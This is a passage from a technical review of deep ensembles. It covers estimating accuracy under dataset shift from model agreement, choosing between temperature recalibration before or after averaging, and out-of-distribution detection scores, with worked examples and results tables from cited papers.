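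The proofs cover regression with little or no regularisation and features that stay fixed during training, so they make the findings of Abe and colleagues plausible but don't establish them for deep classifiers. Dern and colleagues also trained small neural networks on housing data and found that ensembles had about the same error as single networks with the same total number of weights. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the study by Abe and colleagues, so this is not a fully independent replication. But they cite a separate analysis by Ruben and colleagues, based on different assumptions, which also finds that ensembles of random feature models have little advantage over larger single models.

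The argument does not apply to ensembles of models too simple to fit their training data. Averaging such models acts like regularisation and can produce a predictor that a larger model of the same kind would not. Abe and colleagues therefore limit their claim to neural networks and exclude random forests. *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) cites experiments on two-dimensional data in which random forests consistently lost less performance under shift than single learners. This fits with random forests being an exception, but showing effective robustness would require comparing them with single models of equal in-distribution accuracy.

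### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The trend can also be estimated without labels, using agreement, which is how often pairs of networks choose the same class. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when shifted accuracy follows a line against in-distribution accuracy, shifted agreement also follows a line against in-distribution agreement, and the two lines nearly coincide. On satellite images from other years and regions, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. Of the six shifts with a clear line in their main comparison, only CIFAR-10.2 had significantly different slopes, 0.768 for accuracy and 0.839 for agreement. Linear models, random forests and other classical methods did not show this match.

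This is partly understood for in-distribution data. Suppose a share q(k) of all possible members would choose class k for a given input. Two random members then agree with probability Σₖ q(k)². If the shares are also calibrated, so that class k is correct with probability q(k), a random member is correct with the same probability, and agreement equals accuracy. Under shift, this calibration usually fails and agreement exceeds accuracy, yet the linear trend often still holds, even for pairs with different architectures. Baek and colleagues do not fully explain why.

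The simpler version of their method has three steps:

1. For each pair of networks, measure agreement on familiar data and on the unlabelled shifted data.
2. Convert each agreement with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
3. Convert a network's in-distribution accuracy in the same way, apply the line and convert back.

If a is 0.8 and b is −0.3, a network with 95% accuracy on familiar data has Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. The line gives 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.3 = 1.016, so it predicts an accuracy of Φ(1.016) = 84.5% on the shifted data.

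A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the agreement of the particular networks in question. For each pair, it estimates the average converted accuracy on shifted data as

Φ⁻¹(shifted agreement) + a × (average Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(familiar agreement)),

then finds the accuracies that best fit all pairs together, which takes at least three networks. If two networks with 95% accuracy agree on 94% of the familiar inputs and 82% of the shifted ones, their estimate is 0.915 + 0.8 × (1.645 − 1.555) = 0.987, or 83.8%. It is a little lower than before because this pair agrees less on the shifted data than the line predicts.

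The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimates in percentage points. The threshold method counts the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold chosen on familiar data. For the two confidence-based methods, Baek and colleagues report whichever result is better, the one with temperature scaling or the one without.

| Shifted data | ALine-D | Confidence threshold | Average confidence | Agreement alone |
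|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Cells from new laboratory batches | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Tissue from another hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| Animals at new camera sites | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

Five ensemble members of one design have almost the same accuracy and agreement, so their ten pairs lie too close together to determine a slope well. Using checkpoints saved during training can spread the points out. Baek and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a single training run, with average errors of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. Members fine-tuned from one checkpoint also need different randomly initialized last layers, because otherwise they agree too much on shifted data for the estimate to work.

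Since ensembles lie on the same accuracy line as single networks, a user can also put the ensemble's in-distribution accuracy into step 3. Comparing the result with the ensemble's average confidence gives a rough calibration check without labels. If the estimated accuracy is 84.5% and the average confidence is 90%, the ensemble is probably overconfident by about five points. The estimate applies to the dataset as a whole, so it does not identify which predictions are wrong.

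### When the estimate can be trusted

The largest test of such methods is *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compares ten methods for predicting performance without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Its main measure is the rank correlation between predicted and true performance. A value of 1 means the method puts the models in the right order, and a negative value means it tends to reverse them. The agreement method exceeded 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method, while the confidence threshold did so on 19.

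Agreement could rank models well even where calibration had failed. The models were calibrated far worse on the cell images than on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, yet the rank correlation was higher on the cell images, at 0.979 against 0.926. A method based on how much average confidence falls between familiar and shifted data scored −0.738 on the cell images, so it tended to rank the worse models higher. The agreement method also did well, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82, on the product reviews and online comments from WILDS, where averaging copies of DistilBERT barely lowered confidence.

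On the other nine datasets agreement was unreliable, and on two of them it was misleading: Camelyon17 (−0.64) and CheXpert (−0.53), a set of chest X-rays tested on sick women. CheXpert and two other datasets test only the group on which models usually do worst, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the models had learned a false shortcut for these three. In a collection of portraits, for example, most blond people in the training data are women, so networks tend to confidently classify blond men as not blond and agree with one another on the wrong answer. The agreement method worked again when Yu and colleagues tested groups of images without such a shortcut.

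Baek and colleagues recommend checking how well the agreement points fit a line before using the estimate. This check also needs no labels. R² for agreement was at least 0.97 on the six shifts where the method worked well in their main comparison, but only 0.23 on Camelyon17 and 0.42 on the animal photographs. The estimate can still be wrong even when the fit is good. If the correct labels change while the inputs stay the same, for instance because a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease, agreement does not change, and only newly labelled cases can reveal the drop in accuracy.

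## Recalibrating an ensemble before or after averaging

When an ensemble's average confidence differs from its accuracy, the correction that takes the least compute is a temperature, a single number that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. The user can apply temperatures to the members before averaging or to their average afterward, and the choice changes the final probabilities without changing the trained networks. Published advice on this choice conflicts, mostly because some of it is based on in-distribution data and some on shifted data.

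### Four procedures

*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) compares four procedures. All except the first need labelled examples held out from every member's training data.

| Procedure | What the user fits | What the user averages |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | Nothing | The members' original probabilities |
| Calibrate, then average | One temperature per member, tuned on that member's own predictions | The members' rescaled probabilities |
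| Shared temperature | One temperature for all members, tuned so that their average scores best | The members' rescaled probabilities |
| Average, then calibrate | One temperature for the averaged prediction | The members' original probabilities |

An averaged prediction has no logits of its own, so the last procedure uses the logarithms of the averaged probabilities instead. This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1:

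P_T(k) = P(k)^(1/T) / Σⱼ P(j)^(1/T).

As with a single network, rescaling the ensemble's prediction after averaging cannot change the predicted class, but rescaling the members before averaging can, because it changes how much a very confident member affects the average.

Applying a shared temperature to the members before averaging gives nearly the same results as applying a temperature to the average. Rahaman and Thiery found this with 30 members, and Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, found it again on four other tasks, though with a single random seed. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, got slightly better likelihoods in most cases from the shared temperature. The predictions used to tune the temperature therefore matter more than where it is applied. Tuning on each member's own predictions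 calibrates the members, while tuning on the average calibrates the ensemble, and both can't be calibrated at once when the members disagree.

### Why calibrated members give an underconfident average

Rahaman and Thiery show this for two classes. Let y be 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, and let p be the predicted probability of a positive. They define the deviation from calibration as

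DC(p) = E[(y − p)²] − E[p(1 − p)].

The first term is the model's actual squared error. The second is the error it would have if every p were the true chance of a positive. The two are equal for a calibrated model, so its DC is zero. DC is positive for an overconfident model, whose errors are larger than its probabilities imply, and negative for an underconfident one.

Since y is 0 or 1, y² = y, and the expression inside the expectations becomes

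(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = y − 2yp − p + 2p².

Averaging the members' predictions also averages every term here except 2p². The square of an average equals the average of the squares minus the variance, so for the averaged prediction P,

DC(P) = (1/M) Σₘ DC(pₘ) − 2 E[Varₘ(pₘ)].

(Rahaman and Thiery write the last term equivalently as the average squared difference between pairs of members.) If every member is calibrated, the first term is zero and the ensemble's DC is negative whenever any two members differ. More disagreement makes the ensemble more underconfident. The same subtraction offsets the members' overconfidence when they are overconfident, but it can overshoot and leave the ensemble underconfident. Like signed ECE, DC can be zero for a miscalibrated model whose errors cancel out.

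Under shift, the members of an ensemble usually disagree more, which increases the amount subtracted in the identity, but they also become more overconfident. On heavily corrupted images, the increase in overconfidence is larger, which is why the ensembles in earlier tests were still overconfident there.

With more than two classes, Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reach a similar conclusion from the fact that an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. If the members' average confidence matches their average accuracy, then

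ensemble accuracy − ensemble confidence ≥ ensemble accuracy − average member accuracy.

If an ensemble's members are calibrated, the ensemble is underconfident by at least as much as its accuracy exceeds theirs. An ensemble can therefore be both calibrated and more accurate than its members only if they are overconfident. This problem affects only the top prediction. If every member predicts each class at the right overall rate, their average does too.

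### An example with two cues

Suppose a diagnosis depends on two independent cues, each present in half of all patients. The chance of a positive is 0.9 if both cues are present, 0.5 if one is, and 0.1 if neither is. The ensemble has two members, and each uses only one of the cues. When a member's cue is present, the other cue is present half the time, so the true chance of a positive is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. The member predicts 0.7 in that case and 0.3 otherwise, and it is perfectly calibrated.

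| Cues present | True chance | Members | Average | Average with T ≈ 0.39 | True chance after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

When both cues are present, the average prediction is 0.7, but the true probability is 0.9. Each member's prediction reflects uncertainty about the cue it ignores, and averaging keeps this uncertainty even though the other member uses that cue. The identity gives the same result. The members' predictions have a variance of 0.04 in half of the cases and zero in the rest, so the ensemble's DC is −2 × 0.02 = −0.04.

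Applying a temperature to the averaged prediction fixes this. The log-odds are 0.847 for 0.7 and 2.197 for 0.9, so T = 0.847/2.197 ≈ 0.39 turns 0.7 into 0.9, and it leaves 0.5 unchanged. Applying the same temperature to both members before averaging would also work, but each member would then predict 0.9 where its own cue justifies only 0.7.

Suppose the cues become less reliable at a new hospital, so that the chance of a positive is 0.7 with both cues and 0.3 with neither. The repaired ensemble still predicts 0.9 with both cues, which is overconfident by 0.2, while the plain average of 0.7 is correct. Each member is now overconfident, because the chance of a positive given its cue is only 0.6, but averaging cancels this error. If the true chance with both cues had fallen only to 0.8, both versions would be wrong by 0.1, and with a smaller shift the repaired ensemble would be better.

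As the example illustrates, calibrating the members makes the ensemble underconfident on familiar data, but this can offset the overconfidence that a shift would otherwise cause. Nobody seems to have tested whether this mechanism explains the results on real data, where the members receive the same inputs and differ in less regular ways.

### Results on familiar data

Rahaman and Thiery trained residual networks on the full CIFAR-100 training set, which has 100 classes of small images. ECE values from here to the end of the section are percentages, so 9.8% corresponds to 0.098 in earlier tables.

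| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Ensemble, no recalibration | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single network, calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble, calibrate then average | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Ensemble, average then calibrate | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

The ensemble whose members were nearly calibrated had the worst ECE in the table. By Wu and Gales's inequality, the 7.6 percentage points of accuracy gained by averaging account for more than half of this error. The remaining 5.6 points or so come from the drop in confidence where members disagreed. This ensemble still had a much better NLL and Brier score than the calibrated single network. Recalibrating after averaging gave the best scores, but it only improved NLL from 0.782 to 0.770 compared with no recalibration.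 The gain was small because these members were overconfident to begin with and averaging had already corrected much of that.

Wu and Gales also found, on CIFAR-100 with four architectures, that the best temperature for the ensemble was consistently lower than the best one for its members. Their clearest case is LeNet, a small early network that is close to calibrated on its own. Single LeNets had an accuracy of 42.1% and an ECE of 2.9%, while the ensemble had 49.2% and 11.6%. Applying a temperature to the averaged prediction reduced the ensemble's ECE to 2.2%. For the three larger architectures, applying temperatures to the members and to the average gave almost equal ECEs. This would be surprising if Wu and Gales had tuned each member separately, but they don't make clear whether they tuned the members' temperatures on the ensemble's output instead.

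The temperatures were chosen to minimise ECE on the validation data. For one of the larger architectures, this lowered ECE from 2.5% to 1.8% but raised NLL from 0.670 to 0.685. Tuning on NLL, a proper scoring rule, avoids this.

The right temperature also depends on the number of members. Lobacheva and colleagues found that adding members sometimes made the NLL worse when the temperature applied to the average was fixed. Averaging more members lowers the ensemble's confidence further, so a temperature that suits three members can be too high for ten. The best temperature stabilizes as the ensemble grows, but not at 1, and even large ensembles needed recalibration. A user who adds or removes members should therefore fit the temperature again.

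### Eight natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues asked which order works better when the data change. They trained 420 image classifiers, some from random weights and some from foundation models, and tested them on eight tasks:

- two tasks of naming animals and objects, with different subgroups of each class at test time
- identifying animals at new camera sites
- naming objects in paintings, sketches and clip art after training on photographs
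- grading breast density on mammograms from other scanners
- detecting disease in chest X-rays from another collection
- grading diabetic eye disease in images from other countries
- finding tumours in tissue slides that other hospitals had stained.

For each task they built ensembles of three classifiers and recalibrated them on familiar data only, either before or after averaging.

Calibrating the members before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE on the shifted data than calibrating after averaging. On unshifted data, calibrating after averaging gave a lower ECE on five of the eight tasks. The same trade-off appeared in ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models and in those trained from random weights. Roschewitz and colleagues judge that calibrating first gives the better balance overall, and they recommend it for anyone who expects a shift. Ensembling improved calibration under shift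 with either order, so the order matters less than the decision to build an ensemble.

The direction of the result matches the two-cue example. But Roschewitz and colleagues drew the three classifiers at random from a pool of different architectures, such as a small convolutional network and a vision transformer. Such networks can differ a lot in how overconfident they are, and the most overconfident one influences the average most. Fitting a separate temperature to each network corrects this imbalance, which a single temperature on the average cannot do. Part of the advantage of calibrating first may therefore come from mixing architectures, and the advantage could be smaller for the usual kind of ensemble, whose members differ only in their random seed.

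### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

Roschewitz and colleagues also tested a way to prepare a temperature for shifts. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the labelled calibration set. The number of added images was equal to about 10% of that set's size, and each had a target of equal probability for every class. The fitted temperature then has to be high enough to avoid confident answers on the textures, which also lowers confidence on everything else.

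For single networks, recalibrating with the unrelated images worked better under shift than any method without them, even on medical scans that look nothing like textures. Ordinary temperature scaling with the added images did at least as well as a more complex method that was designed for shifted data and computes a separate temperature for each input. There were no significant differences between the methods once they all used the unrelated images. The improvement under shift often came with a higher ECE on familiar data.

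The added images often made ensembles less well calibrated. On shifted data this happened for the eye images, mammograms and tissue slides, and calibration worsened even more on familiar data. This is plausibly because averaging and the higher temperature both reduce confidence, and together they reduce it too far. That explanation fits ensembles whose members each have their own temperature, but it is less convincing when the temperature is fitted after averaging. The added images worsened calibration there too, even though the fit already accounts for averaging.

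Changes to training gave a similar trade-off. Label smoothing spreads a small part of each training label, here 5%, evenly across all classes. Entropy regularisation rewards the network for spreading its probabilities. Among single networks trained from random weights and not recalibrated, those trained with both methods had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. Ensembles of such networks were also much better calibrated under shift than ordinary ensembles, but they often did worse on familiar data. No training method had a consistent advantage for single networks after recalibration, so a user who can fit temperatures has little reason to change the training loss.

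### A contrary result on noisy images

Rahaman and Thiery's one result on shifted data favours calibrating after averaging. They trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested on images with added Gaussian noise.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 59.4% | 6.6% | 1.237 |
| Ensemble, no recalibration | 64.6% | 15.1% | 1.145 |
| Ensemble, average then calibrate | 64.6% | 1.65% | 1.059 |

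This does not directly contradict Roschewitz and colleagues, because Rahaman and Thiery did not use these images to test calibrating the members first. The 15.1% is for an ensemble without any recalibration. Its networks were also trained with mixup, which blends random pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. A network trained to predict "70% cat, 30% truck" for such blends tends to be underconfident on ordinary pictures. Averaging 30 such networks increased the underconfidence, and the ensemble's ECE on clean images was already about 14%.

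The ensemble must still have been underconfident on the noisy images. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments the best temperature was below 1, so it sharpened the predictions, and sharpening could not have lowered the ECE so much otherwise. The noise was a fairly mild shift, since the ensemble's accuracy was only about six points lower than on clean images. In terms of the two-cue example, the ensemble was so underconfident to begin with that this shift did not come close to removing its underconfidence.

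Mixup had the same effect on other methods that average predictions. With mixup on the full CIFAR-100 training set, averaging dropout networks raised ECE from 4.9% to 9.1%, and averaging SWAG networks raised it from 3.3% to 5.5%. It therefore helps to check whether the members are overconfident or underconfident on familiar data before choosing a procedure.

### Members of different kinds

Differences in how the members were trained are a separate reason to calibrate first. *Calibrated Ensembles Can Mitigate Accuracy Tradeoffs Under Distribution Shift* (Ananya Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calibrates a standard network and one trained for robustness before averaging them, aiming to keep the standard network's accuracy on familiar data and the robust network's accuracy on shifted data.

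A two-class example shows why the order affects accuracy here. Suppose the standard network gives class A a probability of 0.99 on a shifted input, while the robust network gives it 0.20. The average is 0.595, so the ensemble predicts A. If calibration first reduces the standard network's 0.99 to 0.75 and leaves the robust network unchanged, the average is 0.475 and the ensemble predicts B. Calibrating before averaging therefore changes each network's influence on the prediction. Applying a temperature after averaging would leave the prediction at A, whatever the temperature.

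Calibrating first does not always improve accuracy. Wu and Gales combined ensembles of three strong architectures on CIFAR-100 with equal weights.

| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.54% | 3.3% | 0.585 |
| Each architecture first | 83.57% | 1.9% | 0.578 |
| Combined prediction only | 83.54% | 1.3% | 0.577 |
| Both | 83.57% | 1.2% | 0.578 |

Here the architectures were similarly good and the data were in-distribution, so the reweighting had little to correct. When Wu and Gales added the much weaker LeNet with equal weight, calibrating each architecture first left the ensemble with an ECE of 12.2%, and the combined prediction needed its own temperature. The case for calibrating first is stronger when the networks are reliable on different inputs, as Kumar and colleagues' networks are.

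### Tuning for the ensemble instead of its members

If good ensembles need overconfident members, then tuning each network to be as good as possible on its own is the wrong objective. Fredsgaard and Schmidt measured how much this worsens the ensemble's calibration on four classification tasks. The table shows the ensemble's ECE when they held out 5% of the training data to fit the temperatures.

| Task | Members | No recalibration | Calibrate, then average | Shared temperature |
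|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 4 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Chemical compounds | 4 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Forest types from map data | 8 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| News articles | 8 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Tuning each member separately was never better than using a shared temperature, and was clearly worse on three of the four tasks. But the shared temperature was better than no recalibration on only two tasks. On the chemical compounds, the task with the least data, both kinds of recalibration made the results worse.

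A calibration set that is too small can do much more harm than that. With only 50 held-out CIFAR-10 images, the average NLL rose from 0.129 without recalibration to 0.544 with a shared temperature, and it varied enormously between runs. The likely cause is that an ensemble with an error rate of about 4% classifies all 50 images correctly roughly one time in eight. The best-fitting temperature is then as close to zero as the software allows, so the ensemble makes every later mistake with almost complete confidence. The problem disappeared with 250 images. Rahaman and Thiery got useful temperatures from 50 images, but their ensemble was wrong on about 30% of them, so the number of mistakes in the calibration set matters as much as its size.

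Holding out more data also leaves the members less to train on. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt held out 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the ensemble's error rate rose from 4.1% to about 4.7%. They recommend holding out 1% to 5%. Rahaman and Thiery tried reusing the training set to fit the temperature, with and without altering the images, but could not get good calibration.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt also applied the idea to training. Users commonly stop training a network when its score on validation data stops improving. Stopping all members when the ensemble's score stopped improving instead let them train for longer, and gave the ensemble a lower error rate and NLL than stopping each member at its own best point. The individual members generally had worse calibration and NLL. Temperature scaling then brought no significant further improvement. On three of the four tasks, the best weight decay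 (a penalty on large weights) was also lower for the ensemble than for a single network.

All of these results are for in-distribution data. Joint tuning removes the underconfidence that seems to help under dataset shift, so its benefits may shrink or reverse on shifted data.

### Scaling disagreement separately

Rahaman and Thiery found that their ensembles became more overconfident, or less underconfident, on test images farther from the training set, even though entropy rose with distance. A single temperature therefore cannot calibrate the ensemble on both near and far images.

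As a simple remedy, Wu and Gales sorted inputs into six ranges by the ensemble's confidence and fitted a temperature for each. This reduced ECE from 1.8% to 1.3% or less for two architectures and slightly increased it for the other two. Two inputs with the same confidence still get the same correction, even if the members agree on one and disagree on the other.

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two numbers instead. Let fₘ be the logits of member m and f̄ the average of all members' logits. The recalibrated ensemble predicts

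P = (1/M) Σₘ softmax( (f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)) / c₁ ).

The constant c₁ is a shared temperature, and c₂ scales each member's distance from the average. Setting c₂ = 1 leaves only the shared temperature, while setting c₂ = 0 makes all members identical. The user tries a grid of (c₁, c₂) pairs and keeps the pair with the lowest NLL on held-out data. This search takes minutes on an ordinary processor and doesn't require access to the networks' weights.

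For example, suppose an ensemble has two members and two classes, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2. If the members' log-odds on an input are 3 and 1, the method changes them to 4 and 0, and the ensemble's confidence falls from 84% to 74%. If the log-odds are 2.1 and 1.9, the method changes them to 2.2 and 1.8, and confidence stays at 88%. The method can lower confidence where members disagree and leave it almost unchanged elsewhere. With c₁ below 1, it can lower confidence where members disagree and raise it elsewhere.

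Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text classification tasks, using both the full training set and a tenth of it for each task. The ensembles contained 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models of several types, including GPT-2 and BERT. JUCAL reduced NLL by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods, and with 50 members it had a lower NLL than every ensemble without JUCAL on all 12 datasets. On most of them, five members with JUCAL also did better than 50 members with temperature scaling applied to their average, while using about a tenth of the computation per prediction.

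JUCAL also improved the ranking of inputs by uncertainty, which matters for deciding when to abstain. Applying a temperature to the averaged predictions had practically no effect on that ranking. In Rahaman and Thiery's small-data experiment, applying a temperature to the averaged predictions widened the gap in median entropy between familiar images and images of unknown classes from 0.36 to 0.52. But sharpening predictions can widen such a gap without making the two groups easier to tell apart.

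JUCAL's promise for shifted data depends on ensemble members disagreeing more as inputs get farther from the training data, which Heiss and colleagues illustrate with toy examples. Their text and image experiments use in-distribution test data and rather large calibration sets. c₂ is also set using in-distribution inputs, so it may not suit the larger disagreements that a shift brings. When all members agree on a wrong answer, fₘ − f̄ is zero for every member and c₂ has no effect.

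### Choosing a procedure

All these procedures use the same trained networks, so comparing them takes almost no extra computation. The best test again uses labelled data from a hospital, year or region held out from training and calibration. The user fits the temperatures on familiar data, applies each procedure to the held-out data and keeps the one with the lowest NLL. If no such held-out data exist, the evidence supports the following defaults.

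| Situation | Procedure |
|---|---|
| A few hundred labelled cases from the new data are available | Average, then fit one temperature on those cases |
| New inputs will resemble the training data | Average, then fit one temperature on held-out familiar data |
| A shift is likely and members are overconfident on familiar data | Calibrate each member, then average, with no second temperature |
| A shift is likely and members are underconfident on familiar data, for example after mixup | Average, then fit one temperature on held-out familiar data |
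| Members differ in design or training method | Calibrate each member first, and add a temperature on the average only if inputs will stay familiar |
| The calibration set contains only a handful of mistakes | Average without recalibration until more labels are available |

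## Detecting inputs from classes outside the training set

Recalibration cannot help with an input whose true class was absent from the training set, because every class the ensemble can predict is wrong. A model trained on CIFAR-10 can predict only ten classes, including cats, airplanes and trucks. If it receives a picture of an apple, the most useful thing it can do is flag the picture for a person to check. To build such a detector, the user chooses an uncertainty score, sets a threshold above which the system flags an input, and tests the detector on unknown classes that resemble the training data as well as on ones that don't.

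### Score, threshold and test data

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark that covers about 40 methods and that papers from 2026 still use. Each detector computes a score S(x) for an input x and flags x if S(x) ≥ λ. The threshold λ should be set using images from the training classes that no ensemble member trained on, since networks are unusually confident on their own training images. A user who can tolerate false alarms on 5% of images from the training classes sets λ to the score that 5% of these held-out images exceed.

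The actual false alarm rate will usually be between about 3.6% and 6.4% with 1,000 held-out images, but could range from 1% to 9% with 100. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) corrects benchmark results for sampling error, which typically lowers the AUROC by about 0.01.

For a CIFAR-10 model, images from CIFAR-100 are near-OOD. Both datasets come from the same collection of tiny pictures, so their images differ mainly in subject. Photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset are far-OOD because they differ in style as well as subject. The benchmark's near group also contains Tiny ImageNet, from which Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images that overlapped with CIFAR classes. The far group also contains handwritten digits, textures and scenes.

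The labels "near" and "far" describe the data, and far images may not be easier for a particular model to detect. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that a single network trained on CIFAR-100 has an AUROC of 0.785 on CIFAR-10 images, which are near, and 0.784 on house numbers, which are far. ImageNet has too many classes to sort unknown images by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues instead used "near" for the datasets that were harder for detectors.

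### What each ensemble score responds to

Besides using the highest averaged probability, the entropy of the average or disagreement alone, the user can compute a detection score for each ensemble member separately and average the results.

One such score is the energy, computed from a member's logits:

E = −ln Σₖ exp z(k).

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 4 and −4. Their energies are about −10 and −4, respectively. The energy therefore reflects the second input's weaker match to its top class, which is lost in the probabilities.

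*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) compares these scores using five ResNet-50 networks, with 200 ImageNet classes as the in-distribution data. The table gives the AUROC on a near dataset of similar ImageNet classes, the AUROC on iNaturalist (a far dataset in OpenOOD), and the average over all nine out-of-distribution datasets.

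| Score | Near classes | iNaturalist | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, highest probability | 0.776 | 0.884 | 0.845 |
| Single network, entropy | 0.782 | 0.896 | 0.860 |
| Single network, energy | 0.760 | 0.908 | 0.886 |
| Ensemble, highest averaged probability | 0.793 | 0.900 | 0.867 |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 0.797 | 0.911 | 0.882 |
| Ensemble, average of members' entropies | 0.798 | 0.917 | 0.881 |
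| Ensemble, disagreement alone | 0.779 | 0.820 | 0.835 |
| Ensemble, average of members' energies | 0.776 | 0.924 | 0.902 |

Disagreement alone did worse than the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist, its false-positive rate at 95% recall was 90%, compared with 59% for the single network's entropy. It also added almost nothing to the other scores. Subtracting it from the entropy of the averaged prediction, which leaves the members' average entropy, changed the average AUROC by only 0.001 and improved the result on iNaturalist.

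This happens because members can disagree strongly only if they are confident in different answers. Most unknown images made the members less confident, which raised their entropy but limited how much they could disagree. Among images with the same average entropy, disagreement was about the same for familiar and unknown images, though slightly higher for textures. Abe and colleagues had earlier found a similar result for shifted images of known classes.

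Disagreement was the best score only on ImageNet-O, a dataset of images from unknown classes that a trained ResNet classified with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that such images also make the members individually confident, which allows them to disagree. Disagreement may therefore be useful as a second score for inputs that single networks classify confidently, though it will miss those on which all the members make the same mistake.

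Xia and Bouganis explain the advantage of ensembles differently. Each member is an imperfect detector, and different members miss different unknown images, so averaging their scores cancels some of the errors. If each score is converted into a probability that the input is unknown, the logarithmic loss of the averaged probability can't exceed the members' average loss. This guarantee doesn't extend to AUROC, although AUROC also improved. Their explanation is also a reason to average the score that works best for a single network. In this test, energy was the best score for unknown data in general, but entropy was better for the near classes.

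*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares ordinary ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks. With 10 or 20 members, the Bayesian ensembles detected out-of-distribution inputs better than the ordinary ones but predicted in-distribution data less well. The best Bayesian method depended on the dataset and the model.

### Training members to disagree

Training ensemble members to disagree on unknown inputs can make their disagreement a good detection score. In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022) do this with a batch of unlabelled data that contains both familiar and unknown inputs, such as a week's X-rays during an outbreak of a new disease. They start from a trained classifier and fine-tune several copies. For example, they train one copy to label everything in the batch as a cat and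 another to label it all as a truck, while continuing to train both on the correctly labelled data.

Training stops early, at the point when the ensemble members agree on familiar images and disagree on unknown ones. Each member learns its false label on unknown images first, because nothing in the labelled data contradicts it. Learning that label on familiar images takes longer, because the labelled data do contradict it there.

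Țifrea and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, with five classes treated as familiar and the other five as unknown. An ordinary ensemble had an AUROC of 0.80, and a threshold that caught 95% of the unknown images would also have flagged 61% of the familiar ones. Their method raised the AUROC to 0.89 and reduced the false alarms to 43% of familiar images. Half of the unlabelled images in this test were unknown, but the researchers report that the method still works when unknown images are much rarer. It suits reviewing data in batches, because it needs examples of the unknown class before it can find more.

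### Ensembles and dedicated detectors

The deep ensemble AUROCs in this table come from *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026), which reports results for five members on the CIFAR-10 benchmark of OpenOOD v1.5. OpenOOD's own main results table does not include deep ensembles. The other AUROCs here come from Zhang and colleagues. Training details may differ between the two papers, so small differences between the ensemble and the other methods mean little.

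| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, highest probability | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Single network, distance to nearest training examples | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| Single network, LogitNorm training | 0.923 | 0.967 |
| Single network, outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 |

The ensemble was clearly better than a single network. In *AOE* (2026), catching 95% of the near unknowns meant flagging 40% of familiar images with the ensemble and 48% with the single network. For far unknowns, the rates were 19% and 32%. On house numbers alone, Zamyatin and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.924 for an ensemble and 0.893 for a single network. Dropout and BatchEnsemble did no better than the single network.

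But a detector that measures distance in a single network's feature space came close to the ensemble, and two methods that change how a single network trains did better. LogitNorm keeps the network from lowering its loss just by making all its logits larger. Outlier exposure trains the network to give all classes equal probability on outside images. It works best when those images resemble the unknown test images, as they did for the near group here.

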